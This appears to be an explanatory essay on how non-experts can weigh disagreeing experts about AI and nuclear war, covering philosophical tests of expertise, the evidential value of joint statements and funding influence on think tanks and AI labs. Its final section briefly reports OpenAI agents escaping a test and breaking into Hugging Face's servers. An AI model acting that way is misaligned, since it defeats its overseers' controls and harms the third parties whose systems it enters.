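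The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test so far. Its organizers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions and their views about long-term risks. The participants' scores were too similar to separate good forecasters from bad ones very well, so this result isn't evidence that forecasting skill doesn't help with rare disasters. But it does mean that picking the most accurate people would not have settled whether to believe the higher or lower estimates of risk.

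To work around the lack of outcomes, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict what the median expert would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. In some earlier tests, people scored this way forecast as accurately as people rewarded for matching the truth. Although the method can identify people who understand the debate, it can't reveal an error that the whole field shares, such as the one Lugar's experts made about the number of nuclear states.

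Superforecasters' skill probably carries over to some parts of the problem better than others. Whether fighting breaks out between India and Pakistan, or whether Iran builds a bomb, is close to the kind of question they have answered well before, but what a president does after an alarm is not. This suggests giving their estimates of how likely a crisis is much more weight than their estimates of how likely a crisis is to turn nuclear.

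The 2024 survey's forecasts can be partly tested fairly soon, because the outcomes of many events it asked about will be known by 2030. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance to fighting between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in a year, and the median superforecaster gave 6.5 percent. If this happens, the result will favor the experts' forecast by about three to one. If it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters' by about 1.2 to one. A dozen such questions could show which group understands how crises begin, but they wouldn't test either group's forecasts of how crises end.

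## How can a non-expert choose between experts who disagree?

If the forecasting record can't show whether the worried or the relaxed experts are right, a layperson needs another reason to believe either side. In papers from 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that trust in experts is necessarily blind, because laypeople lack the evidence and training to follow an expert's reasoning. He still thought such trust could be rational, writing that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself" (quoted in Lackey, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). On his view, people can even gain knowledge by trusting the right expert, but they have no good reason for choosing that expert over a rival.

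Goldman replied that Hardwig had overlooked a second kind of reason. A layperson who doesn't have an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. Suppose a driver is resting in a parked car with closed eyes and hears somebody nearby call out the make and color of each passing car. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions. Then the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. The driver should now stop believing them, despite learning nothing new about the cars.

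A non-expert can't tell just by looking which nuclear experts are unreliable. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that are meant to help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

### A strategist and a psychologist

Suppose a voter has read the articles by the strategist P. W. Singer, who denies that AI will start a nuclear war, and by Herbert Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who think that today's AI could.

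The voter can start with the experts' arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can. In most technical disputes the important premises are esoteric, but here surprisingly many are exoteric. Singer relies mainly on the claim that leaders are too confident in their own judgment to give away the launch decision, and anyone who follows politics has some evidence about that. Slovic and Lin rely partly on a survey experiment whose numbers anyone can read, but neither the voter nor the psychologist can check whether a president in a real crisis would react like the people in the survey.

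When a listener can't judge the experts' claims, Goldman suggests watching how they argue. If one expert keeps rebutting the other's evidence and never gets an answer, that is some sign of greater expertise. He admits that a well-coached speaker can sound quick and smooth without knowing much. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, suggests a simpler test of whether a speaker responds to objections at all. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists six fossil animals in the transition from a four-legged land mammal to modern whales, and the other person just repeats the claim. A listener doesn't need to know any paleontology to see that the objection went unanswered.

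Neither test works on two separate articles, and Singer wrote first and so couldn't respond to the other. The voter would learn more from an hour of the authors questioning each other, but can at least check whether each author reports the evidence correctly. For example, Singer's 95 percent figure for nuclear use may actually be for nuclear signaling. This is at most a minor flaw in the article, because its main argument doesn't depend on the number.

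Credentials are easier to look up. Anderson ranks people from laypeople to holders of science degrees, holders of doctorates in other subjects, active researchers in the field, and the field's leaders, who can be identified partly by honors such as a Nobel Prize. She thinks trust should rise steeply near the top. But she wrote with climate science in mind, which has its own journals and professional societies. There is no comparable field of AI and nuclear war, so the voter first has to decide which field a claim belongs to. Nobody ranks high on the probability of war, but Slovic is near the top of Anderson's scale on how people react to large numbers of deaths. Singer has more expertise on what armed forces are likely to do with new technology, though Lin's work on security policy narrows that gap.

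Credentials are a much weaker reason to trust experts in nuclear strategy than in medicine. As Goldman explains it, credentials deserve trust because some experts have shown their skill in ways that laypeople could see, for example by curing patients or landing a spacecraft on the moon, and then trained and certified others. No expert in nuclear strategy has shown such skill, because nobody has visibly got the main question right. A doctorate in the subject still shows that its holder knows the literature and the methods.

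Experts' interests are also fairly easy to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored work reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of work sponsored by drug companies. But comparing interests helps the voter only if the two sides' interests differ, and everybody who writes for the public shares an interest in being read. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. If people who study nuclear danger tend to exaggerate it to outsiders, perhaps to win funding, comparing two of them will not reveal the exaggeration.

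Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Laypeople in 2000 could not check it, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't. Singer's prediction has no date on which it can be checked like this, because every year without a war is consistent with both the claim that AI will not start one and the claim that it could.

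All this gives the voter a reason to judge each question separately, but not much reason to trust one person over the other on every question. The voter might believe Singer about whether governments want to automate a launch, believe Slovic about how a leader might react to casualty estimates, and remain undecided about the probability of war.

Voters also differ in how well they apply such tests. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) object that Goldman assumes a competent, unbiased layperson, while real people judge a message partly by whether it fits what they already think. They add that nobody has systematically studied how laypeople choose which experts to trust. A voter who already fears AI will probably be impressed by the survey experiment and refuse to excuse Singer's 95 percent. One partial remedy is to ask whether the same slip would have mattered in the other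 article.

### When agreement counts

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement among experts. Goldman shows that if nine other experts side with Singer, whether the voter should too depends on how the nine came to agree.

Suppose that an expert, X, believes some claim. The strength of this as evidence is the likelihood ratio:

P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false)

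When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the voter multiplies that ratio by another one:

P(Y agrees with X, if it is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if it is false)

If Y blindly believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

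In a large group, it matters a great deal whether the experts formed their opinions independently. Suppose ten experts endorse a claim, and each is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If their opinions are independent, meaning that only the truth of the matter links them, the combined likelihood ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or about 1,000 to 1. If nine of them copy the first, it is 2 to 1. A reader who began by giving the claim a 10 percent chance should end up above 99 percent in the first case and at about 18 percent in the second.

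Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that the nine listen to the first expert but also think for themselves, and that each agrees 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 75 percent of the time if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.2. If the nine don't also influence one another, the ten experts together multiply the odds by about 10, and the reader who started at 10 percent moves to about 53 percent.

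Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The second expert might reach the same opinion by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or they might listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections that the first expert missed, and agree only after answering them. Experts who talk to each other can therefore still provide more evidence together than any of them would alone.

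A minority can therefore be more credible than a majority. If three independent experts each have a likelihood ratio of 2, their agreement favors their view by 8 to 1. If fifty experts all copy one leader with the same ratio, their agreement favors their view by only 2 to 1. When the three disagree with the fifty, the evidence favors the three by 4 to 1. Goldman would not trust creationists more than evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

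A layperson usually doesn't know how independent the experts are. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that it is reasonable to assume they are independent, unless there is evidence otherwise, and count how many take each side. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He seems to be right about AI and nuclear war, where the specialists often meet and keep returning to a few cases. If ten strategists all cite Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, they are relying on the same piece of evidence. Similarly, the outlets that repeated CNN's story about the Chinese ship added almost no evidence beyond CNN's sources.

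### Three joint statements

A few people usually write a joint statement and many others sign it, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to its value as evidence. Who signed, what they know about, and how they came to agree matter more.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many of them know as much about AI models as anyone. But the statement mentions nuclear war only as a comparison, not as something AI could cause, so it is not evidence in this debate.

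Even on extinction, the list of names is limited as evidence because readers can't see how many people refused to sign or would have refused. Of the many thousands of AI researchers in the world, a few hundred would probably sign such a sentence whether the risk was large or small. By Goldman's reasoning, the number of signatures is therefore weak evidence. The identity of some signers is stronger evidence, since Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent the technology they were warning about. Severin Field's survey of AI researchers is in one way more informative than the list because it also includes people who disagreed, though most of those he emailed never answered.

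The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration, came out of a three-day meeting in July, held mostly at the pope's summer estate outside Rome. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and says an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also asks governments to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible and to negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons.

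It is surprisingly hard to find out who signed the Rome Declaration. The published text attributes it to "the participants" and names none of them. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reported more than 200 signatories, including academics, innovators and Nobel laureates. *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026) reported that more than 30 laureates gathered in Rome, while a photo caption in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) puts the number of laureates who signed at "over a dozen". The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) confirms that two Nobel Peace Prize winners signed: Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor.

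Many participants at the meeting had relevant expertise. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and nuclear specialists from more than 30 institutions, as well as religious leaders and laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics. However, the public heard mostly from people other than these specialists. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* reports that the speakers at the signing included the physicist David Gross, the journalist Maria Ressa, an astrophysicist, two cardinals and the actor Sharon Stone.

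Gross's Nobel Prize, like Andre Geim's, does not make him an authority on warning software. Mukwege knows far more than most people about what war does to its victims, so he has a good claim to be heard on what is worth protecting. A Vatican official, Andrea Ciucci, told Taboada and Torres Fonseca that the declaration is particularly important because Nobel laureates signed it. Their signatures surely help it get attention, but those of the less famous nuclear and AI specialists would be better evidence about AI in nuclear systems.

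The signatories were also far from independent. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), an account by one of the organizing partners, describes two days of panels and working groups before the launch. One of the declaration's few factual claims about the overall danger is that "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race", meaning as dangerous as the nuclear one. The same sentence appears word for word in the organizers' earlier preparatory materials, which Clarke quotes, so on this point the participants endorsed a conclusion written before they met. Gross said that the declaration's suggestions were simple and that people had heard them before.

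The two days of discussion could still have made the agreement more valuable. If the specialists criticized a draft and the organizers changed it, the participants followed Goldman's second route. Brian Schmidt, another Nobel laureate in physics, told Clarke that bringing the groups together "has clarified the risk". An outsider would need to see the earlier drafts, or know whether anybody declined to sign and why, to judge this. Without that information, it is safer to treat the declaration as the opinion of one well-informed committee than as 200 separate opinions.

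Vague wording also makes a statement easier to sign, so each signature reveals less about what the signer thinks. Hardly anyone favors reckless integration, for example. Even Lowther and McGiffin, who want an automated system for nuclear retaliation, could probably support a ban on reckless integration, since they don't consider their own plan reckless.

The views of some of the declaration's roughly 200 backers may carry extra weight. Bartonitschek, in *Rom*, counts representatives of technology companies among them. The declaration would hold AI developers liable for how their models behave, and people who support rules that could cost their own employers money probably have a reason. It would help to know which companies they came from and whether they spoke on those companies' behalf. A later appeal is a clearer example of relevant competence. On July 29, Clarke reports, more than 1,300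 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". They were describing their own work, so they were in a good position to know, but the warning was not about nuclear weapons.

The Doomsday Clock is a different kind of joint statement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, uses the Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In 2026 the Clock stands at 85 seconds to midnight. The magazine's Science and Security Board agrees on a single setting, so the Clock is closer to one opinion than to many, however large the board is. The setting also combines nuclear war with climate change, biological threats and new technologies, so readers can't tell from it how much of the danger comes from AI in nuclear systems.

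The seconds on the Doomsday Clock do not stand for probabilities. The Clock stood at 89 seconds to midnight in 2025 and has since moved to 85, but nobody can translate that four-second change into a change in risk. Researchers also can't score the Clock's setting for accuracy, as they could in principle score a forecast of 5 percent. A reader can learn from the Clock that a group of serious people is alarmed, and then has to look at their reasons.

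These warnings also overlap. Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who spoke at the signing in Rome, chairs the board that sets the Clock. A year before Rome, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago, where they produced a declaration on preventing nuclear war. Because the Chicago, Rome and Clock warnings share people and arguments, they are not three independent conclusions, though they may look that way to a reader. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 8. The overlap makes the true figure lower, though it is hard to say by how much.

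### Objections to choosing at all

All of this assumes that an expert's opinion is evidence. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi denies this for uncertain questions where the only reason to believe something is that an expert does. He argues that an opinion is evidence only if its source is reliable. In many experiments on forecasting, diagnosis and decision-making, experts did no better than novices, and sometimes no better than chance. He argues that we shouldn't trust an expert who is right 55 percent of the time, since nobody would trust a watch that was.

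He adds that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. An irrelevant number can influence a judge's decision, and doctors choose differently when someone presents the same treatment as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. The order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affects their answers.

The watch is more useful than it sounds. On yes-or-no questions, a source that is right 55 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2. If ten such sources agree and are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is about 7. So even poor experts can be useful in numbers if their mistakes are unrelated. This makes Mizrahi's point about bias the more damaging one. If the wording of a question pushes all ten experts in the same direction, their agreement may reflect only the wording.

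But experts can be biased and still know more than other people. A doctor who is swayed by how a question is worded still knows more medicine than the patient. Mizrahi found many of his studies by searching a database for the words "expert", "novice", "bias" and "judgment", which turns up research on bias but is a poor way to find out what experts get right. His conclusion is also too general, because Tetlock's specialists clearly did better than other people at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons. Mizrahi's pessimism is much harder to rebut on the probability of a nuclear war, where no record shows that specialists do better.

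Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that experts do know more, but laypeople can't use Goldman's tests to find the right ones, because applying the tests takes expertise. He expects that in a debate, well-prepared speakers will outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters. His best example is independence. Scientists constantly depend on each other. They trust their co-authors' measurements, and a biologist relies on evolutionary theory without being a specialist in it. The healthy amount of dependence differs from field to field, so an outsider who learns that two experts rely on the same source can't tell whether this is a flaw. People who reject climate science accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and can point to well-qualified experts and prizes of their own.

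Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert rules on a dispute in somebody else's field, and Levy thinks a layperson who picks a winner is doing much the same thing. In his view, people who rely on credentials and consensus are extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust professors, while the same tests will lead someone who starts with bad sources to more bad sources.

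Levy is right that the tests can't create trust out of nothing. Anyone who checks the Rome Declaration against the organizers' materials relies on a journalist to have quoted them correctly. But some checks need very little knowledge, such as seeing that two sentences are identical or that the 2023 statement makes no claim about AI causing a nuclear war. Deciding how much such facts matter takes expertise. The tests are therefore better at lowering confidence than at raising it. They can show that 200 signatures should count for less than 200 separate opinions, but not how much less.

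Levy also argues that if a test could settle a dispute, people would have used it by now and the dispute would be over. That seems true of climate change, which the public has argued about for decades, but it is less convincing for AI and nuclear weapons, which most voters have barely looked into. His remedy is to build institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognize, much as trade associations once helped buyers who no longer knew the sellers personally. This would be valuable, but it doesn't help a voter who has to choose between two articles before an election next month.

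Lackey avoids the choice by treating experts as advisers, not authorities. A listener who defers to authorities is stuck when two of them disagree, but a listener can weigh what two advisers say, as a juror weighs the witnesses for both sides. Disagreement can then help, because it brings out more evidence.

The main objection to laypeople judging for themselves is that they weigh evidence badly. Suppose a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. In experiments, rats always bet on green and are right 75 percent of the time. Humans bet on green only about three times in four, so they are right about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Defenders of authority conclude that people should always follow the better source and set aside their own judgment. Lackey replies that a listener can give an expert's view so much weight that it almost always prevails, and still reject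 it when it is absurd. This reply seems right. The rats' strategy also wouldn't help a layperson choose between two experts, because it gives no way to tell which one is the better source.

Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how well they explain themselves and answer questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist relies entirely on a colleague's word when telling a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about the tests, and Lackey thinks an expert should be able to. A journalist could apply this test to an AI researcher who says that a president would have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. By asking where that figure comes from, the journalist could soon find out whether the researcher understands the launch procedure or is repeating what a general said. But a patient, clear adviser can be wrong even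 when a rude one is right, so the method helps more with understanding a dispute than with finding out who is right.

### When the tests do not settle it

When experts disagree, Anderson says, laypeople should suspend judgment until the trustworthy ones reach a consensus, and then accept it even if a handful of scientists still dissent. She thinks this is easy with climate change, because a web search quickly turns up a review of the published research in which 75 percent of papers accepted human-caused warming and none rejected it. A similar search on nuclear risk leads to the 2024 survey, in which experts disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe. By Anderson's rule, a voter should accept the experts' broad agreement that humans should stay in charge of the launch decision, but suspend judgment on how likely a war is.

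Suspending judgment is different from assuming that everything is fine. A driver who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold should not cross it as if it will. The voter can instead consider both estimates and check whether they would lead to different decisions.

A non-expert often doesn't have to choose. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a secure crisis communications network would cut the risk of a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 25 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, as the median expert believed, the network would remove 1.25 percentage points of it and save at least 125,000 lives on average. If the risk is 1 percent, as the median superforecaster believed, it would remove 0.25 points and save at least 25,000 lives on average. Somebody who would pay for the network to save 25,000 lives doesn't have to decide which group is right, although the 25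 percent is itself an expert's guess. The disagreement matters more for an expensive measure, which may be worth its cost if the risk is 5 percent but not if it is 1 percent.

The voter with the two articles may not need to choose between them. Singer, Slovic and Lin all fear what leaders will do under pressure, so a measure that gave a president more time would address a worry in both articles. If a choice does depend on who is right, the voter can ask each side what it expects to see in the next two or three years that the other side does not, and write down the answers. Until those predictions can be tested, the voter can lean only slightly toward whichever side seems more credible.

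## Do funders and employers shape what experts conclude?

Comparing two experts can't reveal a bias that their whole field shares, so an outsider also has to ask who pays for the field. Egeland and Pelopidas, researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, studied this for nuclear weapons policy in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They looked at stakeholder funding, which is research money from bodies with an interest in the conclusions.

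One study searched the donor lists of 45 leading foreign policy and defense think tanks. It found that 58 percent had taken money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91 percent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56 percent from both. The sample came from the top 40 think tanks in each field in a 2017 global ranking, a total of 53 because many appeared on both lists. The study excluded Transparency International, which works on corruption, and seven others that disclosed too little.

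Egeland and Pelopidas say that all 45 think tanks took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages account for only 42. The percentages correspond to 26 think tanks that took company money and 41 that took government money, including 25 that took both (26 + 41 − 25 = 42). The other three may be among the nine in the sample that are arms of such governments or have formal links to them.

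The government category is also very broad, covering 39 states, including all NATO members, Japan and Australia, so a small grant from the Dutch foreign ministry counts. The researchers defend this by saying their interviews suggested that money from allied governments also discourages criticism of deterrence. The company money is easier to interpret. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which later helped produce the benchmark on language models in nuclear crises, listed 11 such companies as donors in 2018. They gave it between $1.6 million and $3.6 million.

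Most think tanks don't publish exact amounts, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much each one depends on this money. Some seem to get almost all their income from these sources and others very little. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a donation went to the people who study nuclear weapons or to, say, a program on Latin America.

### From money to conclusions

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who manage grants for funders to find out how funding affects analysts' work. They describe three mechanisms.

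The crudest form of influence is censorship. One senior researcher said they had resigned after a director canceled a project under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee had worked for a think tank that went bankrupt when its biggest donor, a government under an ally's nuclear protection, suddenly withdrew. The interviewee was sure the donor left because the think tank had criticized deterrence. Both accounts are anonymous and give only one side, and the interviewees agreed that such cases are rare.

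Self-censorship seems to be much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to censoring themselves, mostly by avoiding certain topics. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said that recipients know they may get nothing next time if they are "very disloyal". A manager at a weapons company hoped that the think tanks it paid would think twice before contradicting the company's interests, and added, "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce."

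Egeland and Pelopidas think the third mechanism, which they call perspective filtering, matters most. Funders decide which questions and analysts get supported, without changing anyone's conclusions. A company might pay for a study of which new missile to buy, while nobody pays for a study of whether to buy one. In the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel discussion *Think Tank Funding in America*, Pelopidas agreed that analysts sincerely believe what they write, which is the usual defense. But he argued that funding still has an effect if funders' expectations lead a think tank to hire people who already hold the views funders want.

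Counting experts is unreliable when funders choose which ones to support. Suppose there are 100 qualified analysts, and a funder wants to support ten who favor a larger arsenal. The funder can find ten whether 90 of the 100 favor one or only 15 do, so their agreement is almost no evidence about what the rest think or whether a larger arsenal is a good idea. Brett Heinz, who has studied think tanks' ties to the arms industry, calls the result an "artificial consensus" in Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*.

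The interviews are good evidence that all three things happen, but poor evidence of how often they do. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees by asking other interviewees for names, and people who left a think tank unhappy may have been more eager to talk. The researchers say that they did not intend the sample to be representative, and that they have shown that their hypothesis is plausible but have not proved it.

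The interviewees also disagreed about whether it helps to have many donors. One said it gave analysts more freedom, while another said it forced them to water everything down until no donor could object. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, which surveys the sector, told the Quincy panel that how a think tank is funded matters more than who funds it. A think tank with a general grant can choose its own questions, while one funded by individual contracts has to study what the next client wants.

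### Washington's think tanks and the posture commission

In January 2025, the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* presented a database of the money that governments and military contractors gave to 50 leading American think tanks. Between 2019 and 2023, large military contractors gave them at least $34.7 million and foreign governments gave at least $110 million. The American government gave $1.49 billion, but about $1.4 billion of that went to the RAND Corporation, which does research for it under contract. Eighteen of the 50 think tanks disclosed no donors.

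The twenty think tanks that reported receiving company money got an average of about $350,000 a year each. That is small compared with the revenue of a large think tank such as the Council on Foreign Relations, which took in $107 million in 2023. But the money was unevenly spread, with the Atlantic Council getting $10.2 million over the five years. Even a small grant can also decide whether an analyst keeps a job. The Quincy Institute warns that none of its data implies causation.

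Its brief includes one case that supports the suspicion that funders shape experts' conclusions and one that complicates it. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private report on a missile export agreement that stood in the way of the United Arab Emirates' plans to buy drones. The Emirati ambassador praised the report and said it would push the debate in the right direction. The same ambassador was allowed to comment on an Atlantic Council draft about Iran, but its author accepted only some small changes and kept the main argument.

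Funding worries people most when the experts advise a government directly. In 2022 Congress chose twelve people for a commission on the country's strategic posture, meaning the size and makeup of its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Posture Commission Report Calls for Broad Nuclear Buildup* (2023) called the commission's October 2023 report a "full-throated embrace" of a nuclear buildup. The next month, Responsible Statecraft's *US nuke panel packed with weapons industry interests*, co-published with the Guardian, found that nine of the twelve had financial ties to contractors that could benefit or worked at think tanks funded by such companies.

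The nine ties differ a lot as evidence of influence. Jon Kyl, the vice-chair, was a registered lobbyist in 2017 for Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 bomber. Each B-21 costs nearly $700 million, and the commission wanted more of them. John Hyten, a retired general, became an adviser to the head of C3 AI, which does work for the Pentagon, while the commission was sitting. The commission's report recommended staying at the cutting edge of AI. Leonor Tomero's tie is much weaker evidence. She joined a lobbying firm in September 2023, when the report must have been almost finished, and she had earlier worked for a group that wants to eliminate nuclear weapons.

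The commission's director replied that Congress had picked the members for their experience and that they had to follow congressional ethics rules, but did not send the reporters a copy. The report mentioned none of the ties.

It would help to know how common such ties are among everyone with that kind of experience. If three-quarters of them have one, choosing twelve at random would produce nine with ties on average. The three commissioners without known ties also backed the report, so money alone probably doesn't explain its conclusions. The evidence may have persuaded everyone, or Congress may have chosen people whose views were already close. The investigation can't show which, but it does show that readers lacked information they needed to judge the report.

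### Careers, clearances and language

Institutions can influence experts without paying for a conclusion. In Washington, officials who lose their posts when the presidency changes parties often move to think tanks until their party returns. An analyst who hopes to serve in the next administration has a reason to avoid writing anything a senator would object to. But moving between government and think tanks also gives analysts much of the knowledge that makes them worth hearing. Dumbacher can explain the 2024 statement on human control partly because of having worked on it in government.

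Security clearances give the government a stronger hold over experts. An expert without a clearance can't see secret evidence or do many jobs in the field. The government can also revoke a clearance, as it did with Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954 after he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. People with clearances also have to submit much of what they write for review.

James Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, published an article in 2013 that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Officials then declared that it contained secrets, and in 2014 Doyle lost his job. The laboratory called this a layoff, but Doyle believed it was retribution, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Laboratory and Energy Department officials also responded by urging employees to submit all writing related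 to their work for review, even if they wrote it in their own time. This is better evidence of pressure than the loss of Doyle's job, because nobody disputes it and it would affect everyone who worked there.

Carol Cohn described a subtler influence in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). She attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984, then spent a year among specialists like those who had taught it. She learned their language so that she could argue with them, but found that the better she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her and the harder it was to express her own views. The specialists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and had no word for peace. Their closest term, "strategic stability", described a balance of weapons. When she went back to ordinary English, they treated her as ignorant.

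Her evidence is one observer's experience, and technical terms can be useful. "Counterforce", for example, separates attacks on weapons from attacks on cities. But her point explains how people can leave something out for years without anyone telling them to, much as American war planners long left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage. The debate about AI may have terms like this too. "Human in the loop" describes where a person sits in a process, and it is easy to use the phrase without asking whether that person has time to say no. Similarly, AI researchers who talk about whether a model is "aligned" may forget to ask about the aims of the general who uses it.

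### AI laboratories and their critics

The people who know the most about how AI models fail usually work for the companies that sell them. Those companies gain if investors and customers think their models are extremely powerful, but they also gain if regulators and generals think the models are safe. A laboratory's warning that its next model could be dangerous may be sincere, but it also helps advertise how powerful the model is. Outsiders can't simply correct for a laboratory's bias, because they often don't know whether it leads the laboratory to overstate or understate the danger.

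Military contracts give AI companies a reason to avoid saying that their models are too unreliable for a nuclear command center. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that its models would run on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, partly for work on reducing the risk of nuclear war. That July the Pentagon gave four AI developers, including OpenAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The benchmark that CSIS made with Scale AI shows how hard it can be to tell which findings would benefit a company. Scale AI has worked for the Pentagon on military planning software, so it gains if models look safe in a crisis. It also sells testing, so it gains if models look unstable. The benchmark found that the models rarely recommended nuclear use but often changed their answers. A cynic could attribute either finding to Scale AI's interests, which makes that explanation weak. Checking the data the researchers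 released is more useful.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. This resembles what the think tank analysts described, though it is one person's account, and he had left because of such concerns.

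Experts who are worried about AI and nuclear war have funders too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2024 survey of nuclear experts, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that spends heavily on catastrophic risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which held the 2026 roundtable with the Federation of American Scientists, both campaigns and makes grants. Responsible Statecraft (2021) found that the Federation and the Arms Control Association had taken no money from makers of nuclear weapons in the previous year. That removes one conflict of interest, but a group that takes no money from arms makers can still work with an organization that has strong views about AI.

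Perspective filtering is probably the main risk here as well. According to Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, several foundations, including MacArthur and Hewlett, have stopped funding work on nuclear weapons because they saw little measurable progress. If donors who worry about AI replace them, specialists in old warning computers or missile accidents will have a good reason to start writing about AI. There will then be many more reports on AI and nuclear war, even if the danger hasn't changed. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. Onderco, whose own project the Carnegie Corporation funded, says that the influence of foundations in this field remains poorly documented.

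### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

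OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish details. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

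The researchers give different accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. Balesni thinks the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press. They write that Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. They say she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive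 details from documents before sharing them.

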